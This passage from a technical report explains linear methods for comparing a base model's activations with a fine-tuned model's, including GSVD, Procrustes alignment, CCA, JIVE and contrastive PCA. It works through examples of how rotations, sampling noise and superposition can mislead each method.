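GSVD can fit both Gram matrices exactly because it has as many numbers to adjust as it has to fit. Each symmetric $n \times n$ Gram matrix has $n(n+1)/2$ independent entries, so the two together have $n^2 + n$. The axes in $X$ supply $n^2$ adjustable numbers and the angles supply another $n$. With a third Gram matrix, an exact fit normally doesn't exist. For 1,000 neurons, three Gram matrices contain 1,501,500 independent entries, but a single set of axes and its strengths supply only 1,002,000 adjustable numbers. An analyst can therefore run both models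 on a second kind of text and check whether the old filters still diagonalize the new Gram matrices. This tests whether the axes are stable, but not whether the two models' coordinates correspond. The correspondence has to come from outside the factorization, as it did with the pixels in the images that Sobrinho and colleagues compared.

### Rotated coordinates

For a base layer with $G_A = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, the 90-degree turn described earlier gives $G_B = \mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$ and strength ratios of 1/4 and 4. With a cut-off ratio of 3, each model appears to have one model-specific direction.

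Much smaller rotations can do the same damage if the strengths are uneven. For squared strengths $k$ and 1 and a rotation by angle $\varphi$, the ratios are $\rho$ and $1/\rho$, where

$$\rho + \frac{1}{\rho} = 2 + \left(k + \frac{1}{k} - 2\right)\sin^2\varphi.$$

With $k = 4$, a rotation of 10 degrees gives unremarkable ratios of 1.30 and 0.77. With $k = 10{,}000$, a rotation of only 1 degree gives 4.8 and 0.21. The rotation moves a tiny part of the strong direction's activity onto the weak direction, which had very little activity to begin with.

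A rotation does not change the singular values of either matrix taken alone, and the GSVD ratios it produces multiply to 1. If separate SVDs give nearly the same singular values for both models but the GSVD ratios are far from 1, this suggests a rotation.

*QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, rotates the residual stream in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged. A neuron-side comparison of the original and converted models could therefore find large model-specific subspaces even though the two models give identical answers. Models with LayerNorm can also be rotated, even though LayerNorm singles out one direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* explains that the compression method SliceGPT first rewrites such a model in RMSNorm form by moving the centring step into the neighbouring linear maps. Ordinary fine-tuning has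 no step that rotates all the matrices together, so an exact rotation would most likely come from a deliberate conversion.

The shared-axes assumption also fails when one model's hidden neurons have been reordered. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone could do this after fine-tuning a model, which would defeat their test for whether two models number their neurons the same way. They built a second test that matches the neurons before comparing them.

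### Procrustes alignment

The usual remedy for a rotation is Procrustes alignment, which finds the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimizes $\|AQ - B\|_F$. If the SVD of $A^\top B$ is $P D R^\top$, then $Q = P R^\top$. The analyst then applies GSVD to $AQ$ and $B$. In the 90-degree example, both ratios become 1.

*Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) tests a related method, the shared response model, which fits one transformation per network into a common space. The experiment made ten synthetic networks by multiplying the activity of one trained network by ten random orthogonal matrices. The model recovered the similarity structure that the ten networks shared. This is an easy case, because the networks differed only by a rotation.

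The alignment is limited to rotations because allowing every invertible linear map could erase all differences between the networks. If both Gram matrices have full rank, some such map always turns $G_A$ into $G_B$ exactly, which sets all the ratios to 1. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that when the starting weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, rotating the coordinates does not change the distribution of training outcomes, whereas an arbitrary linear change of coordinates can.

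Procrustes alignment needs many paired inputs. A rotation of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million free parameters, so it can fit noise. The analyst should therefore fit it on one set of inputs and compute the GSVD on another. The fit also follows strong directions most closely, so weak directions can remain misaligned by a degree or so. The example with $k = 10{,}000$ shows how much that affects the GSVD.

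Alignment can also remove a real change. If fine-tuning moves a signal to a new direction, the fitted rotation may move it back. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, it is better to compare them both with and without alignment. If $\|AQ - B\|_F$ is barely smaller than $\|A - B\|_F$ on held-out inputs, the original coordinates already correspond about as well as they would after any rotation.

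### Identical functions with different activations

Two models can do the same task with different activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this in networks simple enough to solve exactly. Each network has two linear layers, with hidden activity $W_1 x$ and output $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$ multiplies the hidden activity by $Q$ but leaves the output unchanged.

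If the hidden Gram matrix has full rank, a suitable $Q$ turns it into any other full-rank Gram matrix. GSVD can therefore give any set of positive strength ratios for two linear networks that compute the same function.

Braun and colleagues described all the weights that reach the lowest training error and sorted them into families. In the broadest family, the hidden activity is nearly arbitrary, and they chose one solution in which the plotted activity formed an elephant. The same freedom remains even if the combined map $W_2 W_1$ must be as small as possible. Of two narrower families, one minimizes the hidden activity together with the output weights, and the other minimizes the two weight matrices together. In both, the training data fix $AA^\top$ completely, so the hidden activity can differ only by a rotation.

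Even in the best case, a shared task makes two networks comparable only on the input side. Comparing their neurons needs some other justification, such as both networks having started from the same weights.

Braun and colleagues found that noise in the weights pushes a network towards one of the narrow families, because the solutions most robust to it have small hidden activity and small output weights. Neither noise in the inputs nor good performance on new data has this effect.

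They also let simulated networks drift at random among equally good solutions, then used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on which families the two solutions came from, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. A good linear prediction shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that both networks use it in the same way. A change in function can also occur entirely in later layers, so a fine-tuned model may look unchanged at the layer under study.

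Non-linear networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits. Its neurons were ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input. They reshaped the hidden activity on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants while keeping every predicted label on the training set. They also used changes that preserve the outputs exactly, and two of these translate directly into GSVD errors:

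- One can multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 2 and halve its outgoing weights. If the neuron is uncorrelated with the others, its strength ratio becomes 4.
- A neuron with outgoing weights of zero can respond to anything. If that neuron was silent in the base model, GSVD finds an axis exclusive to the fine-tuned model, with an infinite ratio and no effect on the output.

These altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when Braun and colleagues added noise to the weights, which fits the linear result.

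The analysis covers which weights are possible and assumes no particular learning algorithm. It shows that equal behaviour does not imply equal activations, but it does not show that fine-tuned models differ this much from their original models.

### Lost pairing

A neuron-side Gram matrix is a sum over inputs, so it does not preserve which input produced which activation. Shuffling the rows of $B$ or flipping the sign of every entry leaves $G_B$ unchanged. If $B = -A$, all the ratios are 1 and every direction looks shared, even though the two models' activations have opposite signs on every input.

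This insensitivity was an advantage for Sobrinho and colleagues, because an image of a 4 doesn't naturally correspond to any particular image of a 9. But when two models receive the same inputs, their rows are paired, and comparing only the Gram matrices discards that information.

GSVD already provides the remedy in the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$, which describe each axis's activity across the inputs. The dot product of the two columns for an axis is 1 if both models activate it in the same proportions on every input, near 0 if the activity is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. In the earlier example with a planted direction, the dot product is 1 on the unchanged axis and 0.46 on the changed one. Reversing the order of the fine-tuned model's three rows leaves the ratios at 1 and 4.75, but the dot product on the unchanged axis falls to 0.2. (On the other axis it happens to rise to 0.76.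 Three inputs are far too few for a reliable reading.)

### Too few inputs

When there are fewer inputs than neurons, a neuron-side comparison can find no common axes, while an input-side comparison makes every axis look common. If there are no more inputs than neurons and both activation matrices have full row rank, either model can reproduce any pattern across the inputs as a weighted sum of its neurons, so every canonical correlation equals 1. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for all such models.

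The problem shrinks slowly as the number of inputs grows. For two layers of $n$ neurons with independent random activity, the average squared canonical correlation over $N$ inputs is $n/N$. With 4,096 neurons per layer and 16,384 inputs, the average is still 0.25.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that CKA and Procrustes scores have a similar baseline, which rises with the number of neurons per input. Their correction is to shuffle the rows of one matrix, recompute the score and repeat, 200 times in their synthetic tests. The analyst takes roughly the 95th percentile of these scores, $\tau$, and replaces the original score $s$ by

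$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\, 0\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. An analyst who has searched many pairs of layers for the best match has to correct for the search as well. In that case each shuffle applies to all layers of one model at once, and the analyst records the best match it produces.

The correction can change a conclusion. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on each input's nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85, so some similarity between the models remained.

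Shuffling leaves $G_B$ unchanged, so it cannot supply a baseline for neuron-side strength ratios. It can supply one for the dot products between $U_A$ and $U_B$. Tokens from the same document depend on each other, and Gröger and colleagues note that grouped samples need restricted shuffles that preserve such dependence.

### Constant shifts

Centring hides any constant vector $d$ that fine-tuning adds to the activations, but leaving the data uncentred does not reliably reveal it. If a neuron has mean 0 and variance 1 in the base model, a shift of 2 multiplies its mean squared activation by 5, which looks just like new variation across inputs. If the neuron's mean is instead 100, the same shift multiplies its mean squared activation by only 1.04, although the shift is still twice the neuron's standard deviation.

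The remedy is to subtract each model's own mean before GSVD and report the difference between the means, $d$, separately. The quantity $d^\top \Sigma_A^{-1} d$, where $\Sigma_A$ is the base model's covariance matrix, measures the size of $d$ relative to the base model's ordinary variation. It is 4 in both cases above.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) found that subtracting each model's mean and scaling every activation vector to unit length consistently increased the alignment between different models. The paper treats the mean as a bias that comes from a model's architecture and training. This bias gets in the way when looking for what unrelated models share, but after fine-tuning it may be the main finding, since researchers have observed constant shifts in narrowly fine-tuned models.

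### Ratios that arise by chance

The earlier table of ratios that sampling error alone can produce is based on a limiting law. If we divide each Gram matrix by the number of rows it was computed from, $G_A^{-1} G_B$ is a Fisher matrix, or F-matrix. Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, credit the law to Wachter, who derived it for Gaussian data in 1980. Silverstein in 1985 and Bai and colleagues in 1987 extended it to other distributions.

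Let $y$ be the number of neurons per base-model input and $c$ the number per fine-tuned-model input, with $y$ below 1 and $c$ at most 1. For large samples with the same true covariance, the ratios fill the interval between

$$b_{\pm} = \left(\frac{1 \pm \sqrt{c + y - cy}}{1 - y}\right)^2,$$

with density

$$f(\rho) = \frac{(1-y)\sqrt{(b_+ - \rho)(\rho - b_-)}}{2\pi\rho\,(c + y\rho)}.$$

With 1,000 neurons and 4,000 inputs per model, $c = y = 0.25$ and the ratios range from about 0.20 to 4.9. About 44 per cent of them are below 0.5 or above 2, although the true ratio is 1 in every direction.

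A real difference can disappear inside this spread. Wang and Yao studied pairs of covariances that differ in only a few directions. With the same 1,000 neurons and 4,000 inputs, a true ratio between 0.45 and 2.2 produces no value outside the chance interval. A larger true ratio $a$ does stand out, but in the wrong place, at

$$\frac{a(a - 1 + c)}{(1-y)a - 1}.$$

The planted ratio of 4.75 would appear as about 7.4. *The limits of the sample spiked eigenvalues* (Jiang, Hu and Hou, 2019) presents theory that covers arbitrary covariance matrices and an estimator that recovers the true ratios from the inflated ones.

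All of this assumes independent samples. The spread is smaller when both models receive the same inputs, and in a simple Gaussian case we can calculate by how much. Let the two models have the same covariance, and let the activity along every direction have correlation $r$ between them. For a trial value $\rho$, a change of variables turns $G_B - \rho G_A$ into a difference between multiples of two independent Gram matrices, so the independent law still applies after a conversion. If $\tau$ is an edge of the independent interval, the matching edge $\rho$ for shared inputs satisfies

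$$\rho + \frac{1}{\rho} - 2 = (1 - r^2)\left(\tau + \frac{1}{\tau} - 2\right).$$

For 1,000 neurons and 4,000 inputs, the ranges are:

| Correlation between the models | Range of ratios with no difference in covariance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 to 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 to 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.78 to 1.28 |
| 0.999 | 0.92 to 1.08 |

An analyst who applied the independent range to a lightly fine-tuned model would dismiss many real changes as noise. But the table is only a guide, because real activations are not Gaussian and their correlation varies by direction.

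### Non-linear changes and superposition

GSVD uses only squared strengths and correlations, so it cannot detect some changes. Suppose a neuron's activation $a$ follows a standard normal distribution in the base model and fine-tuning replaces it with $(a^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The new activation still has mean 0 and variance 1, so the ratio is 1, as if nothing had changed. Its correlation with the old activation is 0, as if the two were unrelated, even though the old activation completely determines the new one.

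Averaging over inputs can also hide a change. If fine-tuning multiplies the activity along a direction by $\sqrt{2}$ on half of the inputs and reduces it to zero on the other half, the ratio can again be 1. An analyst can catch this by computing separate ratios for different kinds of input, such as code and conversation.

A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions cannot all be linearly independent. GSVD gives at most one axis per neuron, which is too few for every feature to have its own.

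Two neurons can represent three uncorrelated features, each of squared strength 1, with directions 120 degrees apart. The Gram matrix is then 1.5 times the identity. If the fine-tuned model used three other features, with directions rotated 30 degrees from these, its Gram matrix would be the same, so every ratio would be 1 even though the models have no feature direction in common.

Suppose instead that fine-tuning raises the squared strength of features 1 and 2 from 1 to 2.5 and leaves feature 3 unchanged. GSVD gives ratios of 2.5 and 1.5. The axis with ratio 1.5 points along feature 3, and the other axis is 30 degrees from both feature 1 and feature 2. An analyst who named each axis after the nearest feature would wrongly conclude that feature 3 had become stronger.

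Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of many models and found that the sparse features usually aligned better across models than the dense activations did. This suggests that comparing dense activations can miss agreement between individual features. Their models differed in architecture and training, so the result may not carry over to a base model and its fine-tuned version.

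### Checks before interpreting an axis

Comparing the base model with itself shows how far the ratios spread without any fine-tuning. If the two models will receive different inputs, the analyst can split a set of texts in half, run the base model on both halves and apply GSVD to the resulting activations. Unlike the limiting law, the measured spread includes the effects of non-Gaussian activations and dependent tokens.

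Comparing the base model with itself on the same inputs is useless as a control, because every ratio is exactly 1. One alternative is to centre the data, swap the two models' rows for a random half of the documents, and recompute the ratios. Swapping spreads any systematic difference evenly over both tables but keeps each pair of rows together. Repeating this many times shows how large the most extreme ratio would be if the models were interchangeable. Another control, which takes more compute, is to continue training the base model on general text for the same number of steps. If that produces the same axes, they are not specific to the fine-tuning data.

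GSVD picks the filters with the most extreme ratios in the sample, and those ratios are too extreme for the same reason that 4.75 became 7.4. Fixing each filter $w$ on one set of inputs and computing $\|Bw\|^2 / \|Aw\|^2$ on another corrects for this selection. The result is a fair value for that filter, but it is usually below the true maximum because the estimated filter is imperfect.

The neuron-side and input-side results should then support the same interpretation. Besides the strength ratio and the dot product of the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$, a useful measure is how well a regression on all the base neurons predicts the component's activity in the fine-tuned model. The regression must also be tested on held-out inputs, because with more neurons than inputs it would fit perfectly even if the neurons had no predictive value.

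| Strength ratio | Dot product across inputs | Prediction from all base neurons | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Good | The same signal in the same direction |
| Near 1 | Near 0 | Poor | The same direction with a different signal, or a non-linear change |
| Far above 1 | Near 1 | Good | An existing signal became stronger |
| Far above 1 | Near 0 | Good | An existing signal moved, or the coordinates rotated |
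| Far above 1 | Near 0 | Poor | A signal that the base layer does not carry in linear form |

Real axes will often fall between the rows. In the earlier example, fine-tuning copied neuron 1's activation onto neuron 2. The fine-tuned layer contains no new signal, because the base neurons predict its activity perfectly. Yet the ratios of 5.83 and 0.17 looked like one new signal and one suppressed signal, and the dot product of 0.71 on the stronger axis is inconclusive.

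## Other linear methods for separating shared from specific structure

Other linear methods describe the copied-neuron layer differently from GSVD. Some find patterns that both models can produce across the inputs, regardless of how strongly each model produces them. Others subtract one model's squared strengths from the other's, whereas GSVD takes a ratio.

Most of the disagreements between the methods appear in the worked example from the GSVD section, which has the planted pattern $(1, 1)$ and strength ratios of 1 and 4.75.

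### Canonical correlation analysis and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a filter $w_A$ for the base model and a filter $w_B$ for the fine-tuned model that maximize the correlation between $Aw_A$ and $Bw_B$ over the same inputs. It then finds further pairs whose activity is uncorrelated with that of the earlier pairs.

The calculation has two steps after centring. The analyst first whitens each model, which means changing its coordinates so that every direction has the same strength and no two are correlated. With the triangular factorizations $G_A = L_A L_A^\top$ and $G_B = L_B L_B^\top$, the whitened activations are $A L_A^{-\top}$ and $B L_B^{-\top}$. The second step is an SVD of what the whitened models have in common:

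$$L_A^{-1} A^\top B\, L_B^{-\top} = P D R^\top.$$

The diagonal entries of $D$ are the canonical correlations, which range from 0 to 1. Multiplying the columns of $P$ by $L_A^{-\top}$ gives the base model's filters, and multiplying the columns of $R$ by $L_B^{-\top}$ gives the fine-tuned model's filters.

In the planted example (again without centring), the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.46, and the base filters are $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 4)$, the same as GSVD's. The filters agree when fine-tuning only adds activity that is uncorrelated with the base layer's, because then $A^\top B = G_A$ and each canonical correlation equals $1/\sqrt{\rho_i}$. In this example, the second correlation is $1/\sqrt{4.75} = 0.46$.

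The two methods give different results when fine-tuning changes the strength of an existing signal. Tripling a signal gives a strength ratio of 9, but the canonical correlation stays at 1. In the copied-neuron layer, both canonical correlations are also 1, because a weighted sum of the base neurons reproduces each fine-tuned neuron exactly. CCA therefore does not detect that the information has moved.

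Rotating a layer, or applying any other invertible linear map to it, does not affect CCA's correlations because it does not change which patterns linear combinations of the layer's neurons can produce. The rotated network for which GSVD gave misleading results therefore has canonical correlations of 1 with the base model.

A drawback of whitening is that it gives weak directions the same weight as strong ones. Suppose both models carry an identical signal with squared strength 100, and each also has a noise direction with squared strength 0.01, unrelated to the other model's noise. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, although 99.99 per cent of each model's squared activity is identical.

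*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) uses an SVD to find each layer's strongest directions, keeps commonly enough of them to account for 99 per cent of the variance, and applies CCA to those. The paper follows networks through training with this method and finds that the layers nearest the input settle first. Only the CCA step is invariant to affine transforms, although the paper describes the method as a whole that way. Rescaling one neuron can change which directions are strongest, and therefore which ones the truncation keeps. The truncation can also discard the new directions that an analyst of fine-tuning wants to find. If the base model has squared strengths of 100 and 0 along two directions and the fine-tuned model has 100 and 1, the first direction carries 99.01 per cent of the fine-tuned model's variance. A 99 per cent cut-off therefore drops the second direction, and SVCCA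 gives a perfect score.

CCA has no built-in threshold for which components count as shared, so Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) add a cut-off $\tau$ in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*. To find out what a medical model uses beyond the features that doctors look at, they remove from the model's activations every component whose canonical correlation with those features is at least $\tau$. They remove each component using its filter and pattern, as with GSVD. The remainder is the specific part, though it may still correlate weakly with the doctors' features.

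Tello Ayala and colleagues also add a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of each covariance matrix before whitening. If a direction has variance $v$ in both models and correlation $r$, this lowers the correlation to $rv/(v + \lambda)$. The correlation barely changes for high-variance directions, but it drops from 1 to 0.5 for a perfectly shared direction with $v = \lambda$. This is gentler than SVCCA's truncation, though it can push a weak shared signal below $\tau$ and make it look model-specific.

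### The shared response model

The shared response model, which came from the analysis of brain scans, keeps the strengths that CCA throws away. It assumes that every network shows one common response $S$, with a row for each input and $k$ columns, in its own rotated coordinates:

$$\min_{S,\,W_A,\,W_B} \|A - S W_A^\top\|_F^2 + \|B - S W_B^\top\|_F^2, \qquad W_A^\top W_A = W_B^\top W_B = I.$$

One way to fit it is to alternate between updating $S$ and updating $W_A$ and $W_B$. With $S$ fixed, finding each $W$ is a Procrustes problem. With $W_A$ and $W_B$ fixed, the best $S$ is the average of $AW_A$ and $BW_B$. The problem is not convex, so this procedure may not find the best solution. The shared part of the base model is $SW_A^\top$. The remainder is model-specific structure or noise, which this method does not separate.

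*Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* proves that two networks fit perfectly if and only if their tables of similarities between inputs are identical. The paper also covers 40 image classifiers, ten for each combination of two designs and two datasets. In the last layer of the simpler design, the common response accounted for 91 per cent of the variance on held-out images from one dataset and 89 per cent on the other. It accounted for less in the early layers and in the deeper design, ResNet18. All of these networks started from different random weights, so the figures show how well a rotation can align unrelated networks and do not measure what fine-tuning changes.

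The model has a single strength for each common component, and this is where it disagrees with GSVD. In the first two-neuron layer of this report, fine-tuning raised the difference direction's singular value from 2 to 6. The common response takes the average, 4, and leaves a remainder of 2 in each model. The base model's remainder then has a squared strength of 4, which equals all of its activity in that direction, although the base model has no signal there that the fine-tuned model lacks. GSVD gives the plainer description, a ratio of 9. (PARAFAC2, which comes up again with measurements of real models, allows each network its own strengths as well as its own rotation.)

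### Joint and individual variation explained

Joint and individual variation explained (JIVE) separates the specific part from the noise. It writes each activation matrix as a sum of three:

$$A = J_A + I_A + E_A, \qquad B = J_B + I_B + E_B.$$

The joint matrices $J_A$ and $J_B$ have the same column space, so both are built from the same patterns across the inputs. The individual matrices $I_A$ and $I_B$ contain patterns perpendicular to the joint ones, and no pattern lies in both individual column spaces. $E_A$ and $E_B$ are noise. These conditions make the split of the noise-free part unique. The individual patterns of the two models can still be strongly correlated with each other.

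Lock and colleagues proposed JIVE in 2013 to combine different kinds of genetic measurements on the same patients. Their algorithm alternately refitted the joint and individual parts, and its solution could violate JIVE's own conditions. *Non-iterative Joint and Individual Variation Explained* (Feng, Hannig and Marron, 2015) replaced this algorithm with a direct calculation. The published version of the method, in *Angle-based joint and individual variation explained* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2017), is usually called AJIVE and has three steps.

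1. Take an SVD of each matrix and keep the strongest $r_A$ and $r_B$ components. Feng and colleagues recommend looking for large drops in the singular values and trying several choices.
2. Compute the principal angles between the two sets of input patterns that remain, and count as joint those that are small enough.
3. Project $A$ and $B$ onto the joint patterns to get $J_A$ and $J_B$. What is left, after another truncation at the thresholds from step 1, gives $I_A$ and $I_B$. If a joint pattern turns out to be too weak in either matrix to pass that threshold, drop it.

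The cosines of the angles in step 2 are the canonical correlations of the truncated matrices, so up to this point AJIVE and SVCCA do the same thing. AJIVE adds the rule that an angle counts as joint only if it falls below two bounds.

Analysts can use one bound to check whether two subspaces are more closely aligned than expected by chance. They repeatedly draw two random subspaces with the same dimensions as the real ones, record the smallest angle between them, and use the 5th percentile of these angles as the bound. With many inputs, even a large angle can fall below it. For example, two random 100-dimensional subspaces in the space of 10,000 inputs have a smallest angle of about 78 degrees, so an angle of 70 degrees would count as closer alignment than expected by chance.

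The other bound asks whether noise alone could have pulled one common pattern apart into the two that we see. A theorem by Wedin limits the angle $\theta_A$ by which noise can tilt the base model's patterns:

$$\sin\theta_A \le \frac{\max\left(\|E_A^\top U_A\|,\ \|E_A V_A\|\right)}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

Here $U_A$ and $V_A$ are the input patterns and neuron directions from step 1, $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value kept, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest singular value of a matrix. Two noisy copies of one pattern can be at most $\theta_A + \theta_B$ apart. The analyst can't observe $E_A$, so they estimate the two norms by projecting the data onto random directions outside the kept components. They repeat this 1,000 times and use the 95th percentile of the resulting bounds.

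Feng, Hannig and Marron tested this on artificial data with one joint component, one individual component in the first matrix and two in the second. The values in one matrix were almost four orders of magnitude larger than in the other. The principal angles were 10.99 and 47.11 degrees, and the noise bound was 31.29 degrees. Only the first angle is below the bound, which correctly gives one joint component. This version of the method used the median of the bound and did not yet include the chance bound. The older JIVE algorithm found two joint components in the same data because it counted the first matrix's individual component as joint.

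The result depends on the ranks chosen in step 1. In the 2017 version of the example, the correct ranks are 2 and 3. With 2 and 2, Feng and colleagues found no joint component, because most of the joint signal was in the second matrix's third component. With 3 and 3, the noise bound was too loose to exclude the individual components, which were 45 degrees apart. With 2 and 4, it was looser than the chance bound and therefore useless. They also found that the noise bound is far too loose when a matrix is far from square, which can produce spurious joint components. Activation matrices usually have this shape, because analysts collect many more tokens than a layer has neurons.

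In the planted example, the angles are 0 and 63 degrees. If 63 degrees is above the bounds, the joint part has a squared strength of 3.4 in each model, and the individual parts have 1.6 in the base model and 7.6 in the fine-tuned one. GSVD assigns the same amounts to its two axes, but it treats the second pair as one axis that grew from 1.6 to 7.6, while JIVE splits it into two individual components. An analyst reading the JIVE result could easily conclude that fine-tuning had removed something from the base model, when it only added activity. JIVE makes the opposite error when fine-tuning triples a signal. It counts the signal as joint because the pattern across the inputs stays the same.

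Wang and Li (2020), in *Blind signal decomposition of various word embeddings*, applied JIVE to word embeddings, an older kind of language model that gives every word one fixed vector. Words correspond to inputs, and vector coordinates correspond to neurons. They chose the joint rank with the Wedin bound but fitted the parts with the 2013 algorithm. In one comparison, they used a 300-coordinate version of word2vec trained on Google News and a 400-coordinate version trained on tweets. The two had 191 joint dimensions, which accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in the news version and 73 per cent in the Twitter version. Wang and Li also found that mapping weaker embeddings onto the joint part improved their performance in classifying the sentiment of a text.

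They also report that small embeddings are contained in larger ones of the same type. For fastText with 50 and 200 coordinates, all 50 dimensions of the smaller embedding were joint. One would hope for this result, but a noise bound that is too generous would also produce it, and these matrices had thousands of words and at most a few hundred coordinates. I would not rely much on the joint ranks without a test on shuffled words.

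### Planted tests of CCA and JIVE

Tello Ayala and colleagues constructed a case in which these methods identify different components as shared. Two artificial models each have four components. The first is identical in both models and has a variance of 2. The second has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.7 between the models. The last two have variances of just 0.01 and 0.02, and a correlation of only 0.3 between the models. They aimed to remove the first two components from one model and keep the last two.

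CCA with any cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 does this exactly. AJIVE leaves the second component entirely in the individual part, because a correlation of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees and this calculation has no noise that could explain such an angle. D-CCA, a variant of CCA that requires the specific parts of the two models to be uncorrelated with each other, leaves 86 per cent of the second component's variance recoverable from the specific part. In one setting the original JIVE objective keeps the second component and discards one of the faint ones, since dropping a faint component hardly affects how well it reconstructs the data. Each of these results is calculated correctly, but whether a correlation of 0.7 counts as shared or specific depends on the cut-off, and Tello Ayala and colleagues chose their aim to suit a particular cut-off.

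A larger test favoured JIVE. In *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of medical measurements as linear mixtures of shared signals, signals specific to one measurement, and batch effects (artefacts of how a laboratory collected the data). They fitted several methods and ran a fixed set of statistical tests on each to decide where the signal for a prediction came from. When a signal was specific to one measurement and accounted for about half or more of the variance in the outcome, the tests identified its source correctly in 92 to 96 per cent of cases with a simplified JIVE and in none with CCA. CCA's rate of false claims that a signal was shared rose from near zero with 50 samples to 22 per cent with 1,000, while JIVE's stayed near zero.

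The comparison favors JIVE, though. CCA gave one set of coordinates per measurement with no separate specific part, so the procedure skipped the test that locates a signal and treated every signal it detected as shared. A cut-off like that of Tello Ayala and colleagues would have supplied the missing part. The simulated data also followed JIVE's assumption that shared and specific parts add up. The effect of sample size still carries over to neural networks. More data increases confidence in a method's answer, but that answer can be wrong if the method doesn't model specific signals.

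### Contrastive PCA

Contrastive PCA goes back to the neuron side. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, wanted directions along which a target dataset varies a lot and a background dataset varies little. With the fine-tuned model as the target and the base model as the background, the method solves

$$\max_{\|v\| = 1}\ v^\top (G_B - \alpha G_A)\, v,$$

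with each Gram matrix centred and divided by its number of rows. The solutions are the top eigenvectors of $G_B - \alpha G_A$. They span the part specific to the fine-tuned model, and swapping the two models gives the part specific to the base model. The method does not define a shared part.

For the planted example, with the Gram matrices as they stand and $\alpha = 1$,

$$G_B - G_A = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

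The top eigenvector is $(1, 1)$, the planted direction, with eigenvalue 6, the squared strength that fine-tuning added. No conversion from filter to pattern is necessary. But the answer moves with $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Top direction | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.62) | 8.85 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 6 |
| 2 | (1, 1.62) | 3.85 |
| 4.75 | (1, 4) | 0 |
| 10 | (1, 9.1) | −5.67 |

At $\alpha = 0$ the method is ordinary PCA on the fine-tuned model. As $\alpha$ grows, the method penalizes the base model's activity more heavily, and the direction turns towards neuron 2, where the base model is least active. At $\alpha = 4.75$, the largest strength ratio, the top eigenvalue is exactly zero and the direction is GSVD's filter, $(1, 4)$. This holds in general, because $G_B w = \rho\, G_A w$ can be rewritten as $(G_B - \rho\, G_A)\,w = 0$.

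The value $\alpha = 1$ is right here because fine-tuning only added uncorrelated activity. If it had also multiplied all activations by 1.5, the right value would be 2.25. Abid and colleagues try 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000 rather than looking for one correct value. They group the resulting subspaces by the principal angles between them and show the user one representative from each of a few groups. In their demonstration, the target was 5,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones over photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA captured the grass. With other photographs of grass as the background and $\alpha = 2$, the zeros and ones fell into two clusters. Pictures of bikes or sky worked about as well as the background. This tolerance is useful for exploration, but it means that when comparing two models, a clean-looking result does not show that the background was the right one.

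With $\alpha = 1$, contrastive PCA ranks directions by the difference in squared strength between the two models, while GSVD ranks them by the ratio. If one direction's squared strength goes from 100 to 103 and another's goes from 0.001 to 0.004, the differences are 3 and 0.003, and the ratios are 1.03 and 4. Contrastive PCA therefore ranks the first direction far higher, and GSVD ranks the second higher. This makes contrastive PCA less sensitive to noise in weak directions, but also less sensitive to small new signals. Its result also depends on units, since rescaling one neuron in both models changes the eigenvectors.

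Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues (2022), in *An Online Algorithm for Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, proposed a variant that connects the two methods. Their cPCA* solves

$$G_B v = \lambda\left[(1-\beta) I + \beta\, G_A\right] v, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1.$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary PCA on the fine-tuned model. With $\beta = 1$ it is GSVD's eigenvalue problem, and the solution is GSVD's filter, which one still has to convert into a pattern. Using a value in between amounts to adding $(1-\beta)/\beta$ to the diagonal of the base model's Gram matrix, like the regularization described earlier but on one side only. If the fine-tuned activity is the base activity plus an uncorrelated signal, the ratio minus 1 is a signal-to-noise ratio, which is 3.75 in the planted example.

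Golkar and colleagues compared the original and the variant on noisy digits, protein measurements from mice and artificial data. The variant separated the known groups over a wider range of $\beta$ than the original did over $\alpha$. They also note that the original often works better with a larger $\alpha$ than the simple signal-plus-noise model implies, and that no theory explains why.

### Kernel comparison of embeddings

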